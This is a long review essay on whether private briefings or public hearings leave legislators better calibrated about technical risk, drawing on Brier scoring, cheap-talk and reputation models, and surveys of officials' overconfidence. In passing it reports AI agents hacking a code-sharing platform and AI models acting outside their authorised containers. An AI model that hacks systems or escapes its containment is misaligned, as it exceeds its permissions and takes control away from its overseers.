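# Private Expert Briefings or Public Hearings: Which Gives Legislators a More Accurate View of Technical Risk?

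## What it means for a legislator to be well calibrated about a risk

Legislatures make laws about technologies that few of their members have studied, such as nuclear reactors, pesticides, gene editing and artificial intelligence. Members learn about the dangers mostly from private briefings by experts, public committee hearings and, in many countries, reports by a standing body such as a parliamentary research service or science-advice office. People disagree about which works best. In a private briefing, an expert can admit doubt without it appearing in the news, and a legislator can ask a basic question without looking foolish. But private briefings also exclude people who could point out that the expert is wrong.

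A meeting can succeed by leading to a better law, building public trust, or starting a useful relationship between a legislator's office and a laboratory. A narrower test is whether legislators leave with beliefs about the risk that match the facts, which is harder to judge than it sounds.

Legislators have to act on risks they cannot assess themselves. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI, one of the frontier AI developers (the companies that train the most capable AI models), disclosed that its AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform where programmers store and share code for AI models. Two days later, the US House of Representatives had before it a proposal to let the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this position the "evidence dilemma",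 in which policymakers risk writing useless rules if they act before the evidence is strong and letting serious harm happen if they wait.

The people who could supply the missing evidence often have a stake in the answer. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes how companies that study the effects of their own products come to know far more than the public, and argues for independent assessment so that people with a commercial interest do not control the risk evaluations alone. Campaigners, agencies with budgets to defend and academics seeking grants also brief legislators, and they have stakes too. Briefers with a stake may still be right, but legislators who cannot check their claims have no easy way to tell how much to discount them.

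### Calibration, accuracy and overconfidence

Calibration is the match between the confidence people state and how often they are right. About 70 percent of the things a well-calibrated person calls 70 percent likely turn out to be true. A single judgment cannot show whether someone is well calibrated. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) gives the example of a general who estimates a 70 percent chance of winning a battle and then loses. The general may have judged badly or had bad luck. The only way to tell is to count the victories across all the battles to which generals gave a 70 percent chance.

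Overconfidence means giving probabilities closer to 0 or 100 percent than one's record justifies. Friedman found this habit widespread among national security officials. Accuracy is how close a person's beliefs or probabilities are to the facts, and calibration is one part of it.

The usual measure of accuracy for probabilities comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed scoring forecasters by the squared gap between the probability they gave and what happened. For yes-or-no questions the Brier score is

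Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − xᵢ)²

where n is the number of statements, pᵢ is the probability the person gave to statement i, and xᵢ is 1 if the statement was true and 0 if it was false. Lower is better. Someone who is certain and right every time scores 0, someone who is certain and wrong every time scores 1, and someone who answers 50 percent to everything scores 0.25.

Suppose a briefing on a new reactor design contains five factual statements, three true and two false. Three legislators, Ames, Brandt and Cole, estimate the probability that each statement is true.

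- Ames found the briefer convincing and says 90 percent to all five. Each true statement adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each false one adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. The total is 1.65, and dividing by five gives 0.33.
- Brandt says 60 percent to all five. The true statements add 0.16 each and the false ones 0.36 each, for a total of 1.20 and a score of 0.24.
- Cole says 80 percent to the three true statements and 30 percent to the two false ones. The true statements add 0.04 each and the false ones 0.09 each, for a total of 0.30 and a score of 0.06.

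Brandt is perfectly calibrated. Exactly 60 percent of the statements Brandt called 60 percent likely were true. But Brandt could not tell which ones, and scored barely better than the 0.25 anyone gets by answering 50 percent to every question. Ames does about as badly as a person who picks probabilities at random, a benchmark Friedman puts at 0.335 for his survey. Cole is underconfident and therefore rather poorly calibrated, since everything Cole called 80 percent likely was true and nothing Cole called 30 percent likely was. Cole still has the best score by a wide margin.

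In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that the Brier score equals miscalibration, minus discrimination, plus uncertainty. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between each probability a person used and the share that were true among statements given that probability. Discrimination is the average squared gap between that share and the share of all statements that were true. Uncertainty depends only on the questions, so here it is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for everyone.

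| | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ames | 0.09 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| Brandt | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Cole | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.06 |

If Ames fully accepted a warning about overconfidence, Ames would do as well as Brandt, an improvement of 0.09. Doing as well as Cole would be a further improvement of 0.18, and that takes knowledge of reactors. A briefing can therefore fail by leaving people too sure, or by leaving them suitably modest but no better able to tell a true claim from a false one.

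### Alarm, support and satisfaction

Briefers can't easily tell whether a meeting has left a legislator with an accurate view of the risk. Three other things are easy to observe, and it is tempting to judge the meeting by them instead.

We can judge a meeting by how worried legislators are afterwards only if we already know how worried they should be. If the true chance of an accident is 1 percent and a legislator leaves believing it is 30 percent, the meeting has raised concern but made the legislator's beliefs less accurate. A reassuring meeting does the same if the true chance is 30 percent and the legislator leaves believing it is 1 percent.

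Support for a bill does not show that a legislator is well calibrated about its risks. *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* (Kerr, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which 1,034 British adults were randomly given one of two texts about building a nuclear power plant. One drew on government policy documents and argued for the plant. The other covered similar ground but set out risks as well as benefits, uncertainties, the quality of the evidence and common misunderstandings. Readers of the persuasive text supported the plant more but trusted the text less, rating it 4.70 on a seven-point scale against 4.92 for the balanced text. The experiment could not show whether the persuasive text had raised support or the balanced one had lowered it, and a parallel experiment on COVID-19 vaccines found no difference in average trust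 or in people's intention to get vaccinated. The participants were members of the public, and the gap in trust was small. Still, a briefer who judged the two nuclear texts only by the support they won would have chosen the one readers trusted less, and neither support nor trust shows whose beliefs about nuclear power were more accurate.

A legislator's satisfaction with a briefing is the weakest sign that they are well calibrated. The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026 and afterwards called the meeting very good and productive (Stanciuc, 2026, *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*). That may be a fair description of the meeting, but it isn't evidence about whether Johnson's picture of the risks improved.

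Persuading a legislator means trying to move them to a conclusion the speaker has already chosen, while calibrating them means trying to move them to the probability the evidence supports, whether that is higher or lower than their current estimate. An honest argument for a true conclusion does both. But when a frightened legislator leaves a meeting less frightened because the evidence was weaker than they had thought, the briefing has succeeded at calibration, even though a campaigner for regulation would consider it a failure.

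### The formats in use

A private briefing is a meeting in which experts inform legislators or their staff with no public present and no public record. Sam Altman had several on 29 July 2026, eight days after the Hugging Face disclosure. Rozen (2026), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman discusses rogue agent and new AI models*, reported that he met Senators Raphael Warnock and Bernie Moreno and told reporters that the hack came up "a little bit" but was not the focus. No outside specialist can check the rest of what the senators heard. In a classified briefing, members learn facts they could not get otherwise, but they may not legally repeat them, so they cannot ask an independent scientist whether the briefer has interpreted them correctly. At a roundtable, several experts talk with members without formal testimony and can contradict one another during the discussion.

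A public hearing is a formal committee session with invited witnesses, open to press and public and kept on the record. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Types of Committee Hearings* (2026), every kind of congressional hearing has the formal purpose of gathering information, and House and Senate rules keep hearings open unless the committee follows a set procedure for closing one. The U.S. Senate describes closed sessions as rare and usually about national security. Hearings differ from trials in that witnesses appear under subpoena and under oath mainly in investigative hearings, which deal with alleged wrongdoing, and the chair has wide latitude over how any hearing runs. Members of the minority party cannot convene a hearing or compel a witness, as Stanciuc points out. So when Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, led 18 members in requesting open hearings with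 AI chief executives under oath alongside independent experts, they sent their letter, published by Rep. Greg Casar's office (2026), to Johnson, whose party controlled the schedule.

Written reports let an author choose words carefully, cite sources and give ranges, but readers cannot ask follow-up questions. Letters let legislators ask questions, but the answers depend on the goodwill of the person replying. Casar and colleagues also wrote to OpenAI and to Anthropic, another frontier AI developer, about recent security incidents, and both replied. In *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), Casar's office complained that neither company had released the logs and that Anthropic had not fully answered most of the questions, including how often its models had acted outside their authorised containers.

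| Format | Candour | Cross-examination | Record | Rebuttal by outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private briefing | High, if the briefer wants it | By the few people in the room | None in public | Only if someone passes on the claims |
| Classified briefing | High on secret facts | By members with access | Secret | The law forbids it |
| Roundtable | Moderate; peers are listening | By members and by rival experts | Varies | By the other guests |
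| Public hearing | Lower; press and opponents are listening | By members of both parties | Public | Open to anyone, afterwards |
| Written report | Depends on who reviews the text | None, short of a follow-up | The text itself | Open to anyone, once public |

These entries describe what each format makes possible. A private briefer may be evasive, and a committee may waste its chance to cross-examine.

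### Three variables that travel together

Choosing between a private briefing and a public hearing involves three choices. The first is openness, meaning how much outsiders can see of what is said, from a secret meeting to a live broadcast. The second is the briefer, who may be a member of the legislature's own staff, an independent scientist, an official, a lobbyist, a campaigner or a company representative. The third is the form of the information, which may be a conversation, sworn answers, a slide deck, a table of probabilities or a two-page note.

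Altman's Senate meetings and the hearing Casar wanted differ on all three. The meetings were closed, and Altman talked mainly about his own company's upcoming models. The hearing would have been open, with independent experts and chief executives answering questions under oath. If senators had come out of such a hearing better informed, nobody could have told whether the cameras, the independent experts or the oath was the reason.

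In real cases, the format of a briefing varies along with who gives it and what it covers. Officials give most classified briefings because they hold the secrets. Companies prefer private rooms when the subject is an unreleased product. Research staff write things down because that is their job. A private briefing by a legislature's own scientist and one by a lobbyist may have only their format in common. A clean comparison would have one expert present the same material to legislators assigned at random to a closed room or an open hearing, then give them all the kind of test that Ames, Brandt and Cole took. Existing research addresses only parts of that experiment.

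### Scoring beliefs about disasters that seldom happen

The test works well for statements whose truth someone can look up. It works less well for the risks legislators care about most, because the disaster may never have happened. Suppose the true chance of a certain accident is 1 percent a year. A legislator who says 1 percent every year has an expected Brier score of 0.0099, compared with 0.0100 for one who says the accident is impossible. Over any 20-year stretch, there is an 82 percent chance that the accident does not occur, in which case the legislator who denied the risk has a perfect score of 0. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), a paper on testing AI forecasters, makes the general point that averaging raw Brier scores over common and rare events hides skill at judging the rare ones.

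Scoring forecasts only in the years when disaster struck favors people who overstate the risk. In such a year, a legislator who said 1 percent scores 0.98, while one who says 50 percent every year gets a much better score of 0.25. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) cites the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic as occasions when forecasts drew great attention because the extreme event had happened. A committee that invites the person who "saw it coming" makes the same selection, so it will tend to hear from people who overstate.

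Narrower claims can still be scored. A scorable claim is a statement about risk that is precise enough, with a date or a threshold, for someone to judge it right or wrong later. Claims about what a technology can do are often scorable. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 subject experts and "superforecasters" (people with unusually accurate forecasting records) for forecasts on 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions to be resolved. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3 percent chance and the experts 8.6 percent, so legislators who relied on either group would have been badly surprised. The squared errors were about 0.95 for the superforecasters and 0.84 for the experts.

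The same tournament shows the limit of this method. Accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about catastrophe by 2100, so a legislator cannot use short-run accuracy to identify the most reliable forecaster of long-run danger. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a rule that simply predicted no change, partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. A legislator who denies all risk would do well on such questions for the same reason. Thirty-eight questions is also a small sample, and the next large batch will not resolve until 2030.

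Facts about incidents are quicker to settle because the event has already happened. Seven weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, a letter in *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman After New Reporting* (2026), from Senator Richard Blumenthal's office, cited new reporting and research suggesting that the operation was broader than the company had acknowledged and that OpenAI might have limited an independent audit of it. If a senator left a July meeting 90 percent sure that the public account was complete, anyone who obtains the full logs can check the account against them and score the senator's estimate.

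## What theory predicts when an expert speaks to one audience or two

Economists have modeled how a self-interested expert would behave in a private briefing and at a public hearing. Their models omit most of what happens in a committee, but they let us change the audience while holding the expert and the facts fixed.

Farrell and Gibbons (1989) built the simplest of these models in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*. Economists call a statement cheap talk if it costs nothing to make and the listener cannot immediately check it. Much of what a company tells legislators about an unreleased product is cheap talk. Farrell and Gibbons asked when listeners should believe such statements and whether it matters who else is listening.

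### One sender and two audiences

A company knows whether a risk is high or low. A legislator and a second audience, such as investors or customers, do not, but each wants to act on the truth. Both audiences' actions affect the company.

When the risk is high, let v(H) be the company's gain from the legislator believing it is high rather than low. When the risk is low, let v(L) be the company's gain from the legislator believing it is low rather than high. Let w(H) and w(L) be the corresponding gains from the second audience's beliefs. A negative value means the company would rather that audience got it wrong.

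In a private briefing, only the legislator hears the company, so it tells the truth in both situations only if v(H) ≥ 0 and v(L) ≥ 0. If v(H) is negative, the company says "low" whatever the facts, and a sensible legislator learns nothing from it. At a public hearing, both audiences hear the same statement, so the company tells the truth in both situations only if v(H) + w(H) ≥ 0 and v(L) + w(L) ≥ 0.

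Suppose a reactor builder wants public money for repairs if its design has a serious fault and light regulation if it does not. It does best when legislators know the truth, but its investors would pull out if they heard of a fault. Suppose also that an AI company has a new model that is either powerful and dangerous (H) or weak and safe (L). It wants legislators to think the model is safe and customers to think it is powerful.

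| Company and true state | Legislator (v) | Second audience (w) | Both, in public (v + w) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor builder, high risk | 2 | −3 | −1 |
| Reactor builder, low risk | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| AI company, high risk | −1 | 3 | 2 |
| AI company, low risk | 2 | −1 | 1 |

The reactor builder is honest in a private briefing, since 2 and 1 are both positive. At a hearing it would lose 1 by admitting a fault, so it says "low" either way and nobody learns anything. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion, because the investors' presence prevents the honest communication that would have happened in private. They suggest that treaty talks have the same problem, and that publishing every negotiating statement might leave only "vacuous posturing".

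The AI company is the reverse case. Alone with legislators, it always says the model is weak and safe, and alone with customers, it always says the model is powerful, so neither audience learns anything from it in private. In public, understating the danger would gain it 1 with legislators but lose it 3 with customers, and overstating the power would gain it 1 with customers but lose it 2 with legislators. It therefore tells the truth whether the model is weak or powerful. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline.

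Small changes in the stakes can reverse these results. If the investors' reaction to a fault lowered the reactor builder's payoff by 1 instead of 3, the builder would be honest at the hearing too, because its interest in telling legislators the truth would outweigh its wish to fool investors. The threat of regulation can make a hearing less informative. If legislators threatened the AI company with rules harsh enough to make v(H) equal to −4, admitting danger in public would leave it 1 worse off, and legislators could learn nothing from its public statements.

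The lesson from the AI company also depends on how separate its audiences are. If legislators can read what the company tells customers, they can question it about its sales material in a private briefing, so it can no longer tell each audience a different story. A classified briefing separates audiences most completely, which helps legislators when the briefer is like the reactor builder and hurts them when it is like the AI company.

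Suppose legislators begin by thinking there is a 30 percent chance that the risk is high. If the company tells them the truth and they believe it, their Brier score is 0. If the company always says "low" and they ignore it, they stay at 30 percent and their expected score is 0.21. If they believe it completely, their expected score is 0.30. The legislators in the model know the company's interests and discount what it says, so 0.21 is the worst they can do. At that score they are like Brandt in the earlier example, well calibrated but unable to tell a dangerous product from a safe one. Real legislators may not discount enough, and the model doesn't cover that kind of error.

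### When privacy buys honesty

Farrell and Gibbons prove that a sender who would be honest with each of two audiences separately would also be honest with both together. If the sender doesn't lose by being honest with either audience, the sender doesn't lose by being honest with both, because the combined payoff is the sum of the two. So in this model, a private briefing can give legislators a more accurate view than a hearing only if the expert would mislead someone outside the room.

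The rule weakens when there are more than two possible truths. McLean (2008), in *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, gave the sender three possible types and found cases in which private statements convey information but no public statement is credible. Farrell and Gibbons note that, with three states of the world, a public statement may reveal one state but leave the other two indistinguishable. For example, a hearing might show that a risk is not negligible without showing whether it is moderate or severe.

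Another difficulty is that the briefer often has a say in where the meeting happens. Suppose that, without further information, legislators would leave the AI company alone and customers would buy its product. If the risk is high, silence earns the company 3, because customers buy, and an honest hearing earns it 2. If the risk is low, silence earns it 2, because legislators stay away, and an honest hearing earns it 1. In both cases the company does better by not appearing, even though its statements would be informative only at a hearing. Farrell and Gibbons conclude that such a sender may refuse to speak in public but still be willing to make uninformative statements in private.

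Compelling the company to attend does not solve this, because every version of the model also has an outcome in which the sender says nothing informative and the listeners rightly ignore it. A subpoenaed company can therefore attend without revealing anything useful. The company's preference for a closed meeting is also ambiguous, since the reactor builder would ask for one too. To tell the two companies apart, legislators need to know what each one's other audience wants to hear.

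In *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, Battaglini and Makarov report a laboratory experiment in which adding a second audience changed what senders communicated to the first.

### Experts who want to look competent

An independent scientist may have no stake in whether legislators think a reactor is safe, but still has a career to think about. *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) studies an expert who cares only about appearing competent. Prat sets aside the usual argument for secrecy, that enemies or competitors might learn something useful, and asks whether watching an expert can make the expert's advice worse.

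Prat's abstract worked example can be restated in terms of risk. A technology is equally likely to be dangerous or safe. Half of experts are able and half are poor, and experts do not know which kind they are. An able expert always recognises a danger but can only guess when the technology is safe, while a poor expert guesses every time.

If observers learn only whether the advice turned out to be right, experts look able by being right. They therefore say what they think, and are right 5/8 of the time. If observers also see what the expert advised, the incentive changes. When the technology proves dangerous, an expert who called it safe is certainly a poor one, while an expert who warned of danger has a 2/3 chance of being able. When the technology proves safe, observers learn nothing about the expert's ability and put the chance at 1/2 for both. A warning never harms the expert's reputation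 and sometimes helps it, so every expert warns, including those who privately think the technology is safe. Experts are then right only half the time, and observers can't tell which ones are able.

The model predicts that experts under scrutiny will conform to what people expect a good expert to say. In this example, scrutiny produces too many warnings because of the assumption that able experts stand out by spotting danger. If they stood out by recognising safe technologies, scrutiny would produce too much reassurance.

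Prat's model fits a briefing only loosely, because in the model the person who receives the advice also judges the expert. Legislators hear the advice in either format, but the people whose judgment matters to a scientist's career are mostly colleagues, employers and journalists, who don't hear a private briefing. If the legislators themselves control the expert's next appointment, meeting in private doesn't change the expert's career incentives.

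Experts are less likely to conform if they fear being proved wrong, which can happen only if the outcome becomes known. Prat shows that observing an expert's advice is safer when its consequences are easier to observe. Rare disasters are therefore an especially poor subject for public testimony, because an expert who denies or exaggerates the danger will probably retire before events reveal the error. An expert has more reason to speak honestly in public about a claim that a test will settle next month.

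Prat's result is also relevant to when a record should be published. Sweden, which has the oldest freedom-of-information law, does not release working papers about a public decision until the government has implemented it. The US Supreme Court gave a similar reason for some secrecy in its 1974 ruling against President Nixon, writing that people expecting publication "may well temper candor with a concern for appearances". Committees could apply the same idea by keeping a full transcript of a closed briefing and releasing it after a few years, when some of its claims have come true or failed.

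### Panels of experts

Legislators often hear from a panel rather than a single expert, and secrecy can then cause conformity instead of preventing it. Levy (2007, *Decision making in committees*) studied committees whose members want to look able. When outsiders see only the final decision, members lean towards the outcome the committee's rules already favour. If a reform needs a supermajority, for instance, they vote against reforms more often than they should. This effect disappears when outsiders can see individual votes. But Levy also found that, with the right voting rule, a secret procedure may produce better decisions than an open one.

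Visser and Swank (2005), in *On Committees of Experts*, explain why panel members prefer to agree in public. In their model, competent members see the same truth, so open disagreement reveals that at least one member is not competent. Even members who lost the argument therefore want to support the panel's decision in public. A legislator who hears that a panel is unanimous can't tell whether its members agreed from the start or are hiding a disagreement.

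Concern for reputation can also push a panel towards a bad decision. Suppose a panel should approve a risky project only if every member privately thinks it is good. Outsiders will then take approval as a sign that everyone agreed, which makes all the members look competent. Rejection might mean that the members disagreed, so it makes them look worse. Members who care enough about their reputations will approve a project they doubt. Visser and Swank compare this with the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961. Two CIA officials described the invasion plan too favourably, while other advisers to President Kennedy kept their doubts to themselves. The CIA officials' reputations depended most on the plan because they had developed it.

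Opening a panel's discussion to the public may not show legislators where its members disagree, because the members can meet informally beforehand. *Transparency and Pre-meetings* (Swank, Swank and Visser, 2006) argues that openness would work if members had nowhere else to talk. Outsiders would see any disagreement, so members would have no reason to distort the decision in order to hide it. But members can settle their differences in an earlier meeting and then present agreement in public. If everyone attends the earlier meeting, only the location of the real discussion changes. If some members are absent, the group decides with less information than it would have had if the official meeting had been closed.

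### A rival expert

*A model of expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) examines whether a decision maker does better by consulting two biased experts in turn than by consulting one. If both experts are biased in the same direction, the second adds nothing. If they are biased in opposite directions, consulting both always helps, although a single round of advice never reveals the whole truth. Adding a chance for rebuttal can reveal it.

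In this model, three companies that all want the risk to look small inform legislators no better than the least biased of them would alone, which counts against a common way of choosing witnesses. A company and a campaign group that want to exaggerate in opposite directions are better than either alone, particularly if each can answer the other. The model does not require an audience, so a private roundtable with both sides present would also work. Separate private meetings with the same two guests would work only if each learned what the other had said and could reply.

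A second expert can also help a voting body when the experts have no conflicting interests. *When two experts are better than one*, a paper on shareholders who vote after receiving advice, finds that a second independent expert improves decisions because a challenge to the first expert's advice prompts voters to look into the matter for themselves. This benefit depends on the second opinion arriving before the vote, so a critic who reads the transcript afterward cannot provide it.

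In *A Delegation-Based Theory of Expertise*, a principal who delegates to experts, instead of only listening to them, prefers two experts with equal biases to two with opposite ones. This result applies more to a legislature that hands a decision to agencies or expert bodies than to one that hears a briefing.

### Claims a listener can check

These predictions all change when the briefer holds evidence that can be withheld but not faked. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces this approach to 1981 papers by the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom. The argument, known as unravelling, is that the briefer will disclose such evidence without being forced to.

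Suppose a safety test gives a danger score from 1 to 5, with each score equally likely. Legislators know the company has the result, and the company wants them to believe the score is low.

1. If no company ever published, legislators would assume the average, 3. A company with a score of 1 or 2 would gain by publishing.
2. Silence would then mean a score of 3, 4 or 5, with an average of 4. A company with a 3 would now gain by publishing.
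3. Silence would then mean 4 or 5, with an average of 4.5, so a company with a 4 would publish.
4. Only a company with a 5 has nothing to gain. Legislators can read its silence as a 5.

In this argument, companies disclose without being compelled, whether the meeting is open or closed. But the argument holds only if legislators know that the result exists. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the company never ran the test. A silent company may then have no result to disclose, and legislators who reason correctly will expect its score to be about 3.4. Companies with scores of 1, 2 or 3 still publish, while those with 4 or 5 keep quiet and look only slightly worse than average. The most useful question in a briefing may therefore be which tests the company has run, asked before anyone discusses the results.

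Unravelling also fails if the briefer has a legitimate reason for silence. The security logs that Casar's office wanted from OpenAI and Anthropic would show outsiders how an attack worked as well as how serious it was, so refusing to publish them is weaker evidence of bad news than refusing to publish a test score. Letting members' own technical staff read the logs in a closed session would remove that reason.

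Kartik describes uncheckable talk and unfakeable evidence as the two ends of a continuum. In between, a briefer can lie but may be penalized for it later. Suppose that, in the earlier table, any lie carries an expected loss of 1, counting both the chance of exposure and the penalty. The reactor builder, which would lose 1 by admitting a fault at a hearing, no longer gains by hiding it, and the AI company no longer gains by understating the danger to legislators in private. This modest expected loss makes both companies honest in private and in public. But a company faces that loss only if someone can later show what the company said and that it was false. Public hearings automatically provide a record of what was said, while private briefings do so only if someone takes notes that others can use.

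### Misleading a whole committee

Legislators seldom decide alone, and information that helps each member can still hurt the group. Schnakenberg (2015), in *Expert advice to a voting body*, proves that an expert who speaks to voters before a vote can leave every one of them worse off on average. This can happen under any voting rule that, like majority rule, allows cycles, in which the group prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

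In a simple example, three members represent three districts, and a bill would build a nuclear waste store in one of them. Each member's district gains 1 if the store goes elsewhere and loses 3 if the store is built there. Before anyone knows the site, each member expects to lose a third of a point if the bill passes (two chances of gaining 1 and one of losing 3), so all three vote no. If an expert who wants the store built truthfully announces which district the geology favours, the other two members vote yes and the bill passes. This happens whichever district the expert names, so on average the announcement leaves each member a third of a point worse off than if the expert had said nothing.

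Every statement in that briefing was true, and every member left with an accurate belief about the site, but accurate beliefs do not guarantee a vote that serves the people who hold them. In a related result, Alonso and Câmara (2015) show in *Persuading Voters* that a politician who designs the public evidence voters see can leave most of them worse off under simple majority rule. Voters may then prefer to require a larger majority. In the waste-store example, a unanimity rule would stop the bill.

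Separate private meetings let a briefer tell different legislators different things, which a hearing does not. Suppose each of a committee's 25 members thinks there is a 40 percent chance that a product is safe and will approve it only if that chance is above 50 percent. A lobbyist knows whether it is safe. If it is, the lobbyist tells all 25 members. If it is dangerous, the lobbyist tells 13 members, chosen at random, that it is safe and tells the other 12 that it is dangerous.

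A member who hears "safe" should reason that the lobbyist says this to everyone when it is true and to about half the committee when it is false. The member's estimate that the product is safe rises to 56 percent, and the member votes yes. The committee therefore approves the product every time, although it is dangerous 60 percent of the time. Yet each member who hears "safe" is perfectly calibrated, since products described to them that way are safe 56 percent of the time. A lobbyist who had to speak to all 25 members at once would always say "safe," so members would learn nothing and vote no.

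The trick depends on members voting on their own estimates without discussing them. A five-minute conversation among them would expose it. A closed briefing for the whole committee is therefore quite different from 25 private meetings, although both are closed to the public.

### Predictions about the two formats

The models predict that whether a private briefing or a public hearing gives legislators a more accurate view depends on what the briefer wants, whether anyone can check the claims, and whether a rival expert is present.

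- A private briefing will inform legislators better than a hearing when the briefer wants them to know the truth but fears how investors, employers or the press would react to it.
- A hearing will do better when the briefer wants legislators and some other audience to believe opposite things. Briefers in this position will tend to avoid hearings.
- The format will matter little for test results that legislators know to exist and can have checked, and a great deal for predictions about disasters that nobody now working will see confirmed or refuted.
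- Adding a well-informed opponent with a right of reply will help in either kind of room, and may help more than changing the room.

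## Surveys of how accurate officials are, and what corrects them

Real legislators may be worse than those in these models at judging how much to discount a briefer's statements. Legislators who are already too sure of an answer, or who give weak studies as much weight as strong ones, can leave an honest briefing with false beliefs. Several groups of researchers have therefore surveyed officials to measure how accurate their beliefs are and how those beliefs change when officials see evidence.

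### How often officials are right when they feel sure

*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* reports the largest of these surveys. Between 2015 and 2023 Jeffrey Friedman, who teaches government at Dartmouth College, surveyed 1,894 national security officials taking courses at four military colleges in Europe and North America. About three-quarters were serving officers, and the rest were civilians from foreign ministries, intelligence agencies and similar bodies. The officials came from more than forty NATO allies and partners. In most classes over 90 percent of students took part, which limits the bias from students choosing whether to participate.

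Each official judged 30 to 40 statements, estimating the chance that each was true. One statement was that NATO's members spend more on defense than the rest of the world combined. The officials made 63,130 estimates in all, mostly about present facts, which Friedman could score immediately.

Statements that officials gave a 90 percent chance of being true were true 57 percent of the time, and those they gave a 10 percent chance were true 32 percent of the time. When they answered 0 or 100 percent, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. All nineteen classes were overconfident.

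Friedman compared the officials with the Good Judgment Project, which recruited more than 2,000 volunteers to forecast world events, and with 775 online workers who took the survey given to one class at the US National War College.

| Probability stated | True for officials | True for Good Judgment Project volunteers | True for online workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | 55 percent | 75 percent | 55 percent |
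| 95 percent | 62 percent | 85 percent | 55 percent |

The volunteers answered different questions, so some of their advantage may come from getting easier ones. The online workers are a fairer comparison, and the officials did only slightly better than them. A career in national security seems to do little to prevent overconfidence about the subject.

The officials' average Brier score was 0.280, and 68 percent of them did worse than the 0.250 they would have scored by answering 50 percent every time. The statements they called likelier were true more often, so they had some of Cole's knowledge of which statements were true, but they answered with Ames's confidence. In Murphy's breakdown of the score, uncertainty can't exceed 0.25, so an average of 0.280 means that their miscalibration outweighed their discrimination by at least 0.03. Friedman calculates that 96 percent of them would have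 scored better if they had been less certain of every answer.

These were quick answers to a survey, and officials may do better on work they spend weeks on. Friedman cites a study by David Mandel and Alan Barnes of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, which found the analysts underconfident. Nicholas Miller studied 199 judgments about nuclear proliferation in US intelligence estimates and found that they were overconfident at first but improved over time. So careful written analysis can remove or even reverse the overconfidence people show in quick answers. But legislators often form their views of a technology in much less time than an analyst spends on an estimate, and in those cases the survey is probably a better guide to their accuracy.

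### A bias toward yes

Officials also tended to overestimate the chances that the statement they were shown was true. For 280 questions, Friedman gave half the officials one version and the other half its opposite. One half might estimate the chances that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half the chances that ISIS had killed more. The two average answers should add up to 100 percent, but the total averaged 110 percent and exceeded 100 for 244 of the 280 questions.

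If legislators share this habit, the wording of a question changes what they believe before any expert has spoken. A committee that asks how likely a reactor design is to be unsafe would get a higher estimate of danger than one that asks how likely it is to be safe. Friedman recommends considering several possibilities together. In 2002 US analysts concluded that Iraq was importing aluminum tubes to enrich uranium, but the tubes were for conventional rockets. Friedman suggests that building the inquiry around nuclear weapons may have made this mistake easier to make.

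### Two minutes of warning

Friedman also tested a correction. At the start of the survey, 689 randomly chosen officials read a short text saying that earlier participants had been overconfident and that almost all of them would have scored better by being less certain. The text included a graph of the earlier participants' results, and officials spent an average of two minutes on it. A control group of 643 went straight to the questions.

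The officials who read the warning scored 0.274, and the control group scored 0.291. That is a good improvement for two minutes of reading, but it closed only about 40 percent of the gap between the control group and 0.250.

Friedman attributes 91 percent of the improvement to lower certainty. Estimates averaged 28 points away from 50 percent in the control group and 23 points away among officials who received the warning. Like Ames after a warning, the officials became less certain without learning anything new about the subject.

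Because each official took only one survey, the experiment can't show whether the effect lasts beyond that sitting. That may not matter much for a briefing, because a staff member could put such a page at the front of the papers for every meeting, and the effect would only have to last an hour.

The warning has a more serious problem when applied to rare disasters. Friedman advises officials who think an outcome unlikely to treat its chances as closer to 40 percent than 10 percent. That advice suits the survey's questions, where statements called 10 percent likely were true a third of the time. But if a reactor accident had a true chance of 1 percent a year, a legislator who said 40 percent would have an expected Brier score of 0.162, much worse than the 0.0099 for one who said 1 percent. A general warning to be less certain helps people who are guessing but misleads those who have a good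 estimate from engineering tests or long operating records. Briefers would have to say whether their estimate is a guess or rests on that kind of evidence.

### Words and numbers

Experts often describe risks in words such as "unlikely" or "a remote chance", partly because numbers seem more precise than they are. Friedman collected 13,480 answers from some officials using the phrases that US intelligence agencies recommend. When officials called a statement "almost certain", it was false 32 percent of the time. When they gave it a "remote chance" of being true, it was true 12 percent of the time. The phrases have no exact definitions, so the scoring is looser than with percentages, but the officials were clearly overconfident in words too. The higher error rate for "almost certain" is another sign of the bias toward yes.

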